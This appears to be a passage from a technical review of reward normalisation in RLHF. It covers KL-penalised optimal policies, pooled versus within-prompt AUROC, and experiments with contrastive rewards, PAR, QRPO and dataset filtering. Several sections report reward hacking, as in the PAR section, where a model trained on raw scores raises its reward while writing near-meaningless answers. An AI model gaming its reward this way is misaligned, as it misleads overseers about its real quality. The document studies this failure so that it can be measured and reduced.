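The previous section gave the best policy under a KL penalty of strength γ, π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / γ ), and showed that subtracting a reference mean doesn't change it. A prompt offset cancels for the same reason. (Many papers write π_ref for the starting model π₀ and β for γ.) To see what z-scores do, divide one answer's probability by another's:

π*(y | x) / π*(y′ | x) = [ π₀(y | x) / π₀(y′ | x) ] · exp( [ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ] / γ )

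With z-scores, the exponent becomes

[ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ] / [ γ · s(x) ]

Dividing by the references' standard deviation, s(x), is the same as giving each prompt its own penalty, γ · s(x). When the references have nearly the same scores, the penalty is small and the trained model moves further from the starting model.

For example, if γ = 0.5 and two answers' raw scores differ by 1, training on raw scores multiplies the relative probability of the higher-scoring answer by e², or about 7.4, on every prompt. Training on z-scores multiplies it by about 55 on a prompt with s(x) = 0.5 and by about 2.7 on a prompt with s(x) = 2.

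The higher-scoring answer gains in every case, even when it is wrong. If the starting model answers a prompt correctly half the time, and every wrong answer scores 1 point more than every correct one, then with γ = 1 the best policy for the raw scores answers correctly only 27 per cent of the time. The scores of the starting model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, so z-scoring doubles the gap, and the share of correct answers falls to 12 per cent.

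Using percentiles changes the target in a way that no choice of penalty can reproduce. Suppose the starting model gives three answers with equal probability and they score 0, 1 and 5. With raw scores and γ = 1, training makes the middle answer 2.7 times as likely as the lowest one, and the top answer 55 times as likely as the middle one. The percentiles are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are evenly spaced, so the two ratios become equal for any γ. This change helps if the top score is a reward-model error, because training pushes less strongly towards that answer, but hurts if the large gap correctly marks the only right answer.

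These solutions assume that the references come from a fixed policy, such as the starting model. In GRPO, the references come from the model being trained, so their mean and spread change as it learns.

Centring has a use in training even though it doesn't change the best policy. Policy-gradient methods sample an answer y from the current model π and multiply its reward by ∇ log π(y | x), the direction of parameter change that makes y more likely. If the user first subtracts a baseline b(x) from the reward, the average update loses the term

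b(x) · Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = b(x) · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b(x) · ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible answers, whose probabilities always add up to 1, so a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer leaves the expected update unchanged. The mean score of separately sampled references is such a baseline.

The baseline can change how noisy the updates are. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely answers with rewards of 100 and 101, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the better answer. Without a baseline, one sample gives an update of either −50 or +50.5, which average to 0.25. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 makes the update exactly 0.25 for every sample.

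If the baseline is the mean score of a group of n answers that includes the sampled answer, it depends on that answer. The expected update is then multiplied by (n − 1) / n, which makes it smaller but keeps its direction. The effect of dividing by the same group's standard deviation is less simple, because the divisor also varies with the sampled answer.

### How a pooled AUROC hides weak discrimination

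Normalisation can also change how good a reward model looks in tests. Evaluators often compute one AUROC over all the answers in a test set. This pooled AUROC includes every possible pair of a correct and a wrong answer, and most of those pairs come from different prompts. Let N_same and N_diff be the numbers of correct–wrong pairs from the same prompt and from different prompts, and let A_same and A_diff be the shares in which the correct answer scores higher, with ties counted as half. Then

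pooled AUROC = ( N_same · A_same + N_diff · A_diff ) / ( N_same + N_diff )

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how misleading this can be. An AI agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor could ignore the attempts and score each one by its task's success rate. There are 100 pairs of a successful and a failed attempt. In 81 of them, the success is on the easy task and the failure is on the hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. It ranks one pair wrongly, and the 18 pairs from the same task are ties, which count as half. The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, but within each task it is 0.50.

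The share of same-prompt pairs shrinks as the number of prompts grows. If each of P prompts has the same number of answers, half of them correct, same-prompt pairs make up 1/P of the total, or 1 per cent for 100 prompts. In the agent test sets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.93 per cent of the pairs compared different tasks or different agents. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that a test set with only one answer per prompt has no same-prompt pairs. Bulut also reconstructed a published method that predicts from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning whether its final answer will be correct. Its AUROC was 0.849 pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems.

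Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured the full split. They studied how certain language models are of their own words, not reward models. One of their measures, the logit gap, compares a model's raw scores for the most probable next token and the twentieth most probable, averaged over the whole answer. They tested five models on two sets of competition maths problems and one set of science questions. For the logit gap, the average results were:

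| Pairs of a correct and a wrong answer | Share with the higher logit gap on the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Same question | 0.583 |
| Different questions | 0.801 |
| All pairs (pooled AUROC) | 0.799 |

On average, 99.05 per cent of all pairs came from different questions, so the pooled figure is almost identical to the different-question figure. Someone who saw only 0.799 would overestimate how well certainty can pick the correct answer to a given question. The different-question figure was higher than the same-question figure in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and certainty measure, although the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only 47.

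Part of the advantage comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues also measured how often the question with the higher success rate had the higher average certainty. For the logit gap, this proportion fell from 0.740 to 0.666 when they kept only questions with both correct and wrong answers.

Centring and z-scoring can't change A_same, so any change they make to a pooled AUROC comes from A_diff. Suppose there are two prompts, half the answers to each are correct, and every correct answer scores 1 point above every wrong answer to the same prompt. If the reward model also adds 5 to every score for one prompt, the pooled AUROC is 0.75. Centring against references with the same pass rate raises it to 1, although the reward model already ranked every same-prompt pair correctly. In the agent example, centring lowers the pooled AUROC from 0.90 to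 0.50, because each attempt's score equals the average for its task and all the centred scores are therefore zero.

Frick and colleagues normalised the scores in their benchmark before computing the AUROC, rescaling each prompt's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1. This preserves the order of answers to the same prompt, so it can affect the AUROC only when the calculation compares answers to different prompts.

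### The same problem with language-model judges

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) looks for this split in scores that are closer to a reward model's. GPT-5 acted as the judge, a general language model prompted to mark answers. It marked four answers to each of 5,000 user prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its marks with existing quality labels for the same answers. The correlation between marks and labels was 0.47 over all answers, and 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both.

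Choosing the highest-marked answer achieved only 21.0 per cent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. Landesberg calls this percentage the recovery. The overall correlation was higher because 74 per cent of the variation in the marks and 81 per cent in the labels lay between prompts, and the judge was better at recognising those differences. Ties also caused much of the shortfall, as GPT-5 used only about 20 different marks and gave two answers to the same prompt the same mark about 67 per cent of the time.

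Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on a sample of 500 prompts. For every judge, the overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation. GPT-5.2 had an overall correlation of 0.87, a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4 per cent. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 0.31, 0.23 and 18.6 per cent.

The gap was smaller on 512 maths problems from Frick and colleagues' benchmark, where each answer is either correct or wrong. The correlations were 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts. Frick and colleagues had removed most problems on which fewer than 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent of answers were correct, which limits how much the problems can differ in difficulty. The size of the gap in one test set is therefore a poor guide to its size in another.

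Landesberg also transformed the judges' marks with a fitted curve that never reverses their order. This raised the overall correlation by about 23 per cent on average but did not improve the choices, as the recovery changed by only −0.3 percentage points.

A new judgement can improve the choice where rescaling can't. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly instead of marking them separately, ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. Some of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer, so both recovery figures are higher than they would be for similar answers. But in a smaller test on 100 prompts with four answers each, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was lower when it compared every pair (12.3 per cent) than when it marked answers separately (26.2 per cent).

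## What has normalisation gained in training?

Subtracting a prompt's mean reference score doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty, but converting scores to z-scores or percentiles does. Real training runs stop well short of the best policy, so subtracting the mean can still affect the trained model.

The experiments need careful reading. Training on a reward model often leads to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to write answers that score highly without being better. A rise in the training reward is therefore weak evidence, and experiments need a separate judge. Nearly all the judges measured which answer people or models prefer, and only one of the experiments below checked answers against an objective test. Researchers also tend to change something else along with the normalisation, such as the effective strength of the KL penalty.

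### Subtracting the mean: contrastive rewards

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, researchers from ByteDance, Fudan University and Northwestern University trained models built on Llama 7B, an early language model from Meta. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard RLHF algorithm, which trains the language model alongside a second network, the critic, that predicts the reward. They reduced every reward in training by the mean score of k stored answers that the starting model had given to the same prompt.

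The table compares the resulting models with ordinary PPO. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and its verdict stood if the two judgements agreed. Three human annotators voted on the pairs that GPT-4 called a tie or judged inconsistently, so the "human" results include some of GPT-4's verdicts.

| Task | Win / tie / loss against PPO with k = 5 (%) | Wins minus losses with k = 1, 3, 5 |
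|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 32.4 / 52.9 / 14.7 | 15.7, 11.7, 17.7 |
| Helpful dialogue | 48.0 / 22.5 / 29.5 | 2.9, 14.7, 18.5 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 59.0 / 13.0 / 31.0 | 3.0, 15.0, 28.0 |
| Safety dataset | 36.7 / 32.7 / 30.6 | Not tested |

The published numbers contain some slips. The summarisation row adds up to 103 per cent. For helpful dialogue, the paper's main results give 58.0 per cent wins and 35.0 per cent losses, the same figures as for a different comparison on summarisation. The table therefore uses the helpful-dialogue numbers from the experiment on k.

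On two of the three tasks, a single reference answer brought almost no gain, while five brought a clear gain. But each task had only about 100 test prompts, so the difference between wins and losses has a standard error of roughly 7 to 9 points. The overall advantage on summarisation is probably real, but the trend from one reference answer to five is much less certain.

The size of the gain also differed between two outside reward models. On the dialogue data, PairRM preferred the contrastive model's answer to PPO's in 77.2 per cent of cases, while UltraRM-13B did so in 54.4 per cent. On the safety data the figures were 76.3 and 51.8 per cent. In a further test starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose only from 6.88 with PPO to 6.90, but the average success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers fell from 11.6 to 4.3 per cent.

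### What could explain the gain?

The reference scores are fixed before training, so the number of references, k, doesn't change which policy is best. It can affect only the path that training takes.

One possible explanation is noise. Suppose the starting model's scores vary with variance s² within each prompt, and the prompt means vary with variance B. The raw rewards in a batch then have a total variance of s² + B. Subtracting the mean of k references removes B but adds the sampling error of that mean, leaving

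s² + s²/k = s² · (1 + 1/k)

With s² = 1 and B = 4, the variance falls from 5 to 2 with one reference and to 1.2 with five. If B is smaller than s², a single reference makes the rewards noisier than no reference. This fits the weak results for k = 1. PPO's critic should learn to predict the prompt means anyway, but that takes time, and centring makes the task easier.

The other explanation has nothing to do with references. PPO implementations often divide rewards by a running standard deviation. The researchers found that this slowed learning and removed it. They then multiplied the centred reward by

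λ = (running mean of the raw reward) / (running mean of the centred reward)

to restore its original size. If raw scores average 4 and centred scores average 1, λ is 4. Multiplying the reward by 4 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the KL penalty by 4, so the contrastive model is free to move further from its starting point. Early in training the ratio is also unstable, because the model still writes answers like the references and the centred scores average about zero. The comparison with PPO therefore tests centring and a changing penalty together.

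### The theorem behind contrastive rewards

The same paper offers a theoretical explanation. It simplifies the reward to 0 or 1 and uses one reference answer per prompt. Let p be the probability that an answer is truly good, ε₀ the probability that the reward model gives 1 to a bad answer, and ε₁ the probability that it gives 0 to a good one. Theorem 3.1 states that the average difference between the candidate's reward r and the reference's reward r_base is

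(1 − ε₀ − ε₁) · P(r ≠ r_base) · (2p − 1)

The researchers interpret the first factor as a penalty on prompts where the reward model is unreliable, and the last as a lower weight on difficult prompts.

A simple case shows that the formula is wrong. Suppose the reward model is perfect, and the candidate and the reference come independently from the same policy, which gives a good answer 30 per cent of the time. Both rewards average 0.3, so the average difference is zero. But the two rewards differ with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and 2p − 1 is −0.4, so the theorem gives −0.168. The formula makes the same error on any prompt where fewer than half the answers are good, giving a negative average difference when a policy is compared with itself.

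The error is in the appendix proof, which assumes from conditional independence that the candidate and the reference are equally likely to get the same reward whether the candidate is good or bad. In the example, a good candidate matches the reference's reward 30 per cent of the time and a bad one 70 per cent of the time.

The correct result is simpler. If the reward model has the same error rates on both policies' answers, a policy with a share p of good answers has an average reward of ε₀ + (1 − ε₀ − ε₁) · p. Let p_new be that share for the model in training and p₀ the share for the starting model. The average difference is then

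(1 − ε₀ − ε₁) · (p_new − p₀)

The difficulty factor has disappeared. The reliability factor remains, but it also multiplies p in the raw reward, so subtracting the reference didn't create it. The experiments also fit poorly with the idea that contrastive rewards put less weight on hard prompts, because these rewards tended to help more on prompts where the starting model's average score was low.

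### Centring combined with a curve

Wang and colleagues separately tested the two parts of their method, centring and the log-sigmoid, so their experiment is more informative about centring. They trained PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using reward models with 220 million parameters.

They repeated the training with many strengths of KL penalty and compared models that had moved equally far from the starting model. This comparison gives no unfair advantage to a transformation that merely shrinks or enlarges the rewards. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every distance, as judged by two models not used in training. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, which could share some of the small model's errors. The other was a PaLM-2 model prompted to choose the better answer.

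On the helpfulness task, they also tried each half of the method alone. Centring alone left performance unchanged, which fits the theory, since centring should not change the best policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without centring gave worse results than the raw reward. So centring helped here because it set the point at which the log-sigmoid flattens.

The transformed reward also reduced two habits that the reward models favoured. Models trained on raw rewards formatted more answers as lists when trained for helpfulness, and more often told users to see a therapist, doctor or other professional when trained for harmlessness.

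Wang and colleagues then trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together. Suppose one answer has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on each quality, while another has a 45 per cent chance on the first and 99 per cent on the second. Both answers have the same sum of raw Bradley–Terry scores, but the sum of the log-sigmoids favours the balanced answer, by a factor of 1.8 with γ = 1. Summing the transformed rewards produced more answers that improved on both qualities, and it also helped in best-of-n selection, which involves no training. That part of the gain comes from how the two reward models are combined, not from steadier optimisation.

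### Keeping the reward within bounds

Fu and colleagues call their averaged sigmoid Preference as Reward (PAR). Its values lie between 0 and 1, so an answer gains little from an extreme raw score. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, and compared PAR with seven other remedies for reward hacking. DeepSeek-V3, a language model unrelated to the reward model, judged the answers against those of the starting model.

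| Training reward | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03 | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid centring | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Average of several reward models' weights | 60.7 | 4.73 |
| Running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended instructions, the model trained on raw scores lost almost every comparison, although its reward kept rising. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, it produced a string of technical words with hardly any meaning.

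The second-best method used no reference answers. It rescales every reward by the lowest and highest values seen so far in training, regardless of the prompt. Apart from the slow drift in those two values, this rescaling is equivalent to a stronger KL penalty. The penalty coefficient in these runs was only 0.005, and Fu and colleagues found that raising it from 0.01 to 0.1, with nothing else changed, improved the win rate. PAR also weakens the reward, since the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4. Much of the large gain over raw scores may therefore come from limiting the reward rather than from comparing answers to the same prompt.

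Centring still had a benefit of its own. A plain sigmoid of the raw score did substantially worse than PAR with a single reference answer, and other S-shaped curves also worked better after centring. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that a curve needs a sensible zero point. The two studies' results differ for the log-sigmoid. In Fu and colleagues' test, the model trained with it scored below the starting model on AlpacaEval. The log-sigmoid is bounded above but not below, and Fu and colleagues, unlike Wang and colleagues, did not tune the penalty separately for it.

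A second set of experiments used Anthropic's dialogue data, four starting models and GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, training on raw scores collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, while training with PAR stayed stable. For Qwen3-4B-Base, both rewards worked and PAR had no clear advantage. Two of the researchers rated 200 pairs of answers from the PAR training of Gemma2-2B by hand. They preferred the trained model's answer in 70.0 and 71.5 per cent of pairs, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5 per cent.

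PAR's effect was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic and already uses z-scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate ended near 0.62 with PAR and 0.52 with raw scores. On Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores ended slightly ahead, at 0.84 compared with 0.81 with PAR. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR adds little to the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer during training, so it matters less when developers stop.

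### Training on percentiles

Balashankar and colleagues provide the cleanest test of percentiles as rewards in PPO. They scored 100 reference answers per prompt and trained PaLM-2 S on each candidate answer's percentile among those scores. Their comparisons included PPO on the raw reward. They ran each method with several penalty strengths and plotted win rate against KL divergence, so the comparison doesn't depend on the size of the rewards.

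For ordinary sampling, percentiles gave a better trade-off than the other methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched the best of them on summarising Reddit posts. The average percentile is a win rate against the starting model, so this method trains directly for something close to what the test measures. A larger PaLM-2 reward model judged the answers, and its judgements matched human preferences in 76 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

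The percentile model also did about as well as GRPO. GRPO has to sample new answers for comparison throughout training, whereas the percentile method can reuse its stored ones.

The paper's headline gains, of up to 3 per cent on helpfulness and 8 per cent on summarisation, come from applying a further transformation to the percentile. Balashankar and colleagues wanted a model whose best of four answers would beat the starting model's best of four. Best-of-4 selection usually discards poor answers, so training can concentrate on producing a few excellent ones. They therefore trained on exp(10 · C), which rises steeply as the percentile, C, approaches its maximum. For harmlessness, they used a curve that penalises low percentiles, because an attacker can sample many answers and use the worst. This improved the worst-of-4 win rate by up to 5 per cent. These figures combine the percentile with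 a curve designed for the test, so they don't measure the value of normalisation alone.

### How percentiles let a model learn from single answers

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, uses the percentile to solve a mathematical problem. In the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, a constant Z(x) has to divide π₀(y | x) · exp(r/β) to make the probabilities sum to one. (Here β is the strength of the penalty, called γ in earlier sections.) Rearranging gives

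β · log[ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] = r(x, y) − β · log Z(x)

If Z(x) were known, training would be a simple regression. For each answer in a dataset, the developer could compute the right-hand side and adjust the model until the left-hand side matched it, without needing a critic or new samples.

The constant is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's answers:

Z(x) = E[ exp( r(x, y) / β ) ],  with y drawn from π₀

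Rare, very high scores dominate this average when β is small. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate would need about 10⁴⁰ samples if the scores follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1.

Other methods avoid the constant by comparing two answers to the same prompt. Subtracting one answer's equation from the other's cancels β · log Z(x), just as it cancels a prompt offset. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with pairs in which one answer is preferred, and REBEL does it with the difference between two reward scores. Both methods need two answers per prompt and can learn only from the difference between those answers.

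QRPO replaces the reward with the percentile. Because the starting model's own answers have percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average becomes a simple integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · ( exp(1/β) − 1 )

Every quantity in the regression is now available for a single answer. With q for its estimated percentile, training minimises

[ q − β · log Z − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]²

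For β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β · log Z is about 0.77. Answers above the 77th percentile should become more likely and the rest less likely. The target probability is 10 times the starting probability for an answer at the top and about 0.07 times for one in the middle. These multipliers are the same on every prompt, so a wrong answer that outscores all the starting model's other answers gets the same tenfold increase as a correct one in that position.

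### Estimating the constant from a dataset instead

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, also train by regression on single answers, but keep the original rewards. Their method, Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO), estimates the constant from the n answers to the same prompt in the dataset:

Ẑ(x) = Σⱼ π₀(yⱼ | x) · exp( r(x, yⱼ) / β )

Adding c to every reward on a prompt multiplies Ẑ(x) by exp(c/β), so the offset cancels from the regression target. RPO is therefore a form of baseline subtraction that uses an average weighted towards high scores instead of the mean.

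The true Z(x), however, sums over every possible answer, and a few long answers have only a tiny share of the starting model's probability. With the formula as printed, the target probabilities of the dataset's answers to a prompt add up to 1, so every other answer has a target of zero. If the dataset has only one answer to a prompt, its target is 1 whatever its reward. If it has two that were equally likely under the starting model, a reward difference of 1 with β = 1 gives targets of 0.73 and 0.27. Training towards these targets is closer to imitating the dataset's answers, with more weight on the better ones, than to solving the original problem.

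Faye and colleagues report that RPO consistently beat supervised fine-tuning and two other methods that learn from single answers, KTO and DRO, on automatic metrics and in language-model judgements. DRO is the most similar to RPO, as it trains a second network to predict β · log Z(x). Replacing that network changes the optimisation as well as the baseline, so beating DRO doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation. Faye and colleagues also standardise the rewards over the whole training set. This only changes β in their formula, because the subtracted mean cancels and the divisor rescales the penalty.

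### QRPO's results in chat and programming

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for answer length. They trained 225 models with each method and selected the best on separate validation data. Every method used the same reward model, ArmoRM. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the answers with those of a fixed competitor. Each cell gives the length-adjusted win rate, followed by the unadjusted rate.

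| Starting model and dataset | QRPO | DPO | SimPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6 / 56.5 | 47.7 / 53.7 | 49.2 / 49.6 | 46.3 / 45.5 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8 / 65.6 | 39.4 / 34.3 | 47.0 / 39.2 | 39.5 / 37.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4 / 46.6 | 42.1 / 49.8 | 44.0 / 49.9 | 40.7 / 46.5 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 / 36.7 | 38.8 / 39.0 | 38.8 / 34.8 | 31.5 / 35.5 |

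With Llama, QRPO won both comparisons. With Mistral, its length-adjusted lead on Magpie-Air was small, and it tied with DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback. On the unadjusted win rate, DPO beat it on both datasets and SimPO beat it on one.

The methods rank differently by reward score than by win rate. For Llama on UltraFeedback, SimPO's answers had a higher average ArmoRM score than QRPO's (0.1539 against 0.1504), but QRPO's unadjusted win rate was 26 points higher. For Mistral on Magpie-Air, DPO had the highest length-adjusted reward, but QRPO had the highest length-adjusted win rate.

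These gains are hard to credit to the percentile itself. QRPO learns from single answers while the other three methods learn from pairs, so the loss changes along with the reward. The selected models also used only one reference per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference, the estimated percentile is 1 if the answer scores at least as high as the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Matrenok and colleagues also found that QRPO was less biased towards long answers than DPO and SimPO, but REBEL was too, and it uses reward differences without percentiles. They attribute the lower bias to learning directly from ArmoRM's scores instead of turning them into preferences.

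The programming experiment comes closest to measuring correctness. The reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed on problems from LeetCode, a coding-practice website. The starting model, again Llama 8B, passed 20.9 per cent of tests on average. QRPO raised this to 32.7 per cent, compared with 30.2 for DPO, 26.1 for REBEL and 22.3 for SimPO. QRPO's lead over DPO is modest given the reported uncertainties of 1.0 and 1.4 points. The tests supplied the reward, so there was no reward model that could mistake a plausible but wrong program for a correct one. The averages count programs that passed only some of their tests, so they aren't the share of correct programs.

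## Is a prompt's average score an error to remove or information to keep?

When training rewards an answer for beating other answers to the same prompt, the prompt's average score has little influence on what the model learns. The average matters far more when someone filters a large dataset, because it affects which prompts the kept answers come from.

Suppose a reward model gives the answers to one prompt an average score of 6 and the answers to another an average of 2. One view is that the gap is an error. The first prompt may be shorter or may concern a topic that the reward model scores highly, and an answer shouldn't get credit for its prompt. The opposite view is that the answers to the first prompt really are better, perhaps because the question is easier. A typical answer to that prompt may then be more worth including in the dataset than an unusually good answer to the other one.

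Both views can be partly right. The reference mean μ(x) is the sum of the prompt's offset and the references' quality, and the scores alone can't separate the two. But labels from outside the reward model can show which of them varies more. Assume that the prompt scale is 1, and let V_c be the variance of the offset across prompts and V_q the variance of the references' mean quality. If offset and quality are unrelated, the best simple correction subtracts only part of the mean:

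r(x, y) − λ · μ(x),  with λ = V_c / (V_c + V_q)

If only the offset varies, λ is 1 and full centring is right. If only quality varies, λ is 0 and the raw score is best. With V_c = 1 and V_q = 3, λ is 1/4, so it is best to subtract a quarter of the reference mean. So the disagreement is about the size of λ, which can differ between reward models and between datasets.

### Keeping the best 30 per cent of a pool

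The most direct evidence comes from *Poolwise*. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pool answers to many prompts, keep the 30 per cent with the highest scores and measure the quality of the kept answers with labels that the reward model didn't produce. They then centre the scores and repeat the selection. Centring doesn't change the order of answers to each prompt, so any change in quality must come from keeping more answers to some prompts and fewer to others.

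The main pool comes from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated answers. The pool has 378 prompts with four answers each, and one annotator rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The 30 per cent cut keeps 454 of the 1,512 answers. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. Selecting by raw score gave 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model.

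Centring on twelve references per prompt lowered the average for all six main reward models, and every 95 per cent confidence interval lay below zero:

| Reward model | Learned from | Kept answers replaced | Mean rating of answers added | Mean rating of answers dropped | Change in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
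| Tulu-3-8B | Pairs | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

The last column is the share of answers replaced times the difference in rating between the answers added and the answers dropped. In the first row, this is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. Centring removed about three quarters of that reward model's advantage over random selection, compared with about a seventh for the model in the last row.

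In the table, the two reward models that lost the most from centring were among the three trained on pairs. The theory of offsets might suggest the opposite, because pairwise training leaves the offsets free and so should give these models the most to gain. Six models that also differ in their training data can't establish a rule, but the result does show that an offset isn't necessarily random just because the training loss leaves it free.

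Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also ask how much of the remaining shortfall comes from poor ranking within prompts. They imagine someone who knows all the ratings and decides how many answers to keep from each prompt, but has to take them in the reward model's order. For the first model in the table, the answers kept this way could average 3.70, close to the 3.73 possible when selecting by the ratings. Selection by raw score reached 3.27 and selection by centred score 2.94. Across the six models, selection by raw score lost 0.36 to 0.48 points by keeping too many answers from some prompts and too few from others, and only 0.035 to 0.055 by misranking answers to the same prompt.

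Those figures overstate what a better reward model could achieve, because the imagined person also exploits the chance errors of single annotators. They still show where centring does harm. It took places from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers, as an earlier section reported, and gave 28 to 91 more of the 454 places to the third with the worst-rated answers.

The loss appeared at every cut from 10 to 70 per cent, not just at 30 per cent, and was largest at 10 per cent for five of the six reward models. It also appeared when two language models acted as judges, at 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

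*Poolwise* tests only centring. Z-scores and percentiles, like centring, give the references the same average on every prompt, so they probably discard the same information. They also change the spread of scores, so their loss could be larger or smaller than centring's.

### Summaries and checkable instructions

An annotator can give a fluent wrong answer a high helpfulness rating, so these ratings are not correctness labels. A prompt can also have a high average rating only because every answer to it is pleasant to read. The second of two further tests replaces the annotator with a program.

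The first additional test uses RoSE, a set of news summaries labelled by the share of an article's key facts that each summary contains. The pool has 500 articles with eight summaries each. Centring lowered the average share of key facts for five of the six reward models, by up to 5.2 percentage points, though the confidence interval for one of the five included zero. The exception was ArmoRM, whose change of +0.3 points is not evidence of a gain because the interval ran from −0.7 to +1.5.

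The other test uses IFEval, whose prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. The pool has 541 prompts with six answers each. After centring, the share of selected answers that passed the strict check fell by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points, and every confidence interval for the change lay below zero.

All six answers passed on 218 of the IFEval prompts, and all six failed on 54. For these prompts, which make up half of the total, the order of the answers doesn't matter, only the number kept. The 218 easy prompts alone have 1,308 passing answers, more than enough to fill the 974 places. A user who wants answers that pass would therefore benefit from taking many from those prompts, but centring makes the average reference score zero on both groups.

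The same two small language models wrote both the candidates and the references for IFEval. A prompt that is easy for the candidates is therefore easy for the references, so the reference mean reflects much of the quality that the user wants to keep. IFEval comes closest of the three tests to measuring correctness, although an answer can follow every format instruction and still be wrong in substance.

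### Would a different or smaller correction work better?

The choice of references affected the size of the loss, but no set that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried produced a gain over raw scores for any reward model. Besides the two models that wrote the usual twelve references, they tried a third, Phi-3.5-mini. Six of its references per prompt caused smaller losses than six from either of the other two models. These losses ranged from 0.02 to 0.26 points on HelpSteer, and the loss for DPA-Mistral was too small to distinguish from zero.

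On RoSE, the authors also replaced the newly generated references with summaries from other published systems, and the loss grew for every reward model. One likely reason is that these summaries are more like the candidates, so their mean score tracks the candidates' real quality more closely and subtracting it removes more information about that quality. If so, making the references more like the candidates makes comparison within a prompt fairer but selection across prompts worse.

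Another possibility is that full centring subtracts too much. The authors tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, chose the best on half of the HelpSteer prompts and applied it to the other half. The best value was 0 in every case but one, where it was 0.1. They also pulled each prompt's reference mean slightly towards the average over all prompts, a standard way to reduce sampling noise. The answers this selected were still 0.04 to 0.31 points worse than those selected with raw scores, so a noisy mean can't explain much of the loss.

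A more flexible approach is to let the data choose separate weights for the two parts of the score. The authors predict an answer's rating as

û = a + b_W · [ r(x, y) − μ(x) ] + b_B · μ(x)

Here b_W is the weight on the answer's score minus the reference mean, and b_B is the weight on the reference mean itself. If the two weights are equal and positive, the formula ranks answers exactly as the raw score does. If b_B is zero, it ranks them by the centred score. Values of b_B between zero and b_W correspond to partial centring with λ = 1 − b_B / b_W.

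When fitted on one half of the prompts and tested on the other, this formula changed the average rating of the selected answers by between −0.011 and +0.018 points compared with raw scores. Several other calibrators, including one that predicted the probability of a rating of at least 2, gained at most 0.024 points, and the confidence interval for that gain also included zero. With fewer than 200 prompts in each half, a small real gain would be hard to detect. But the results are consistent with the raw score already giving the prompt mean roughly the right weight.

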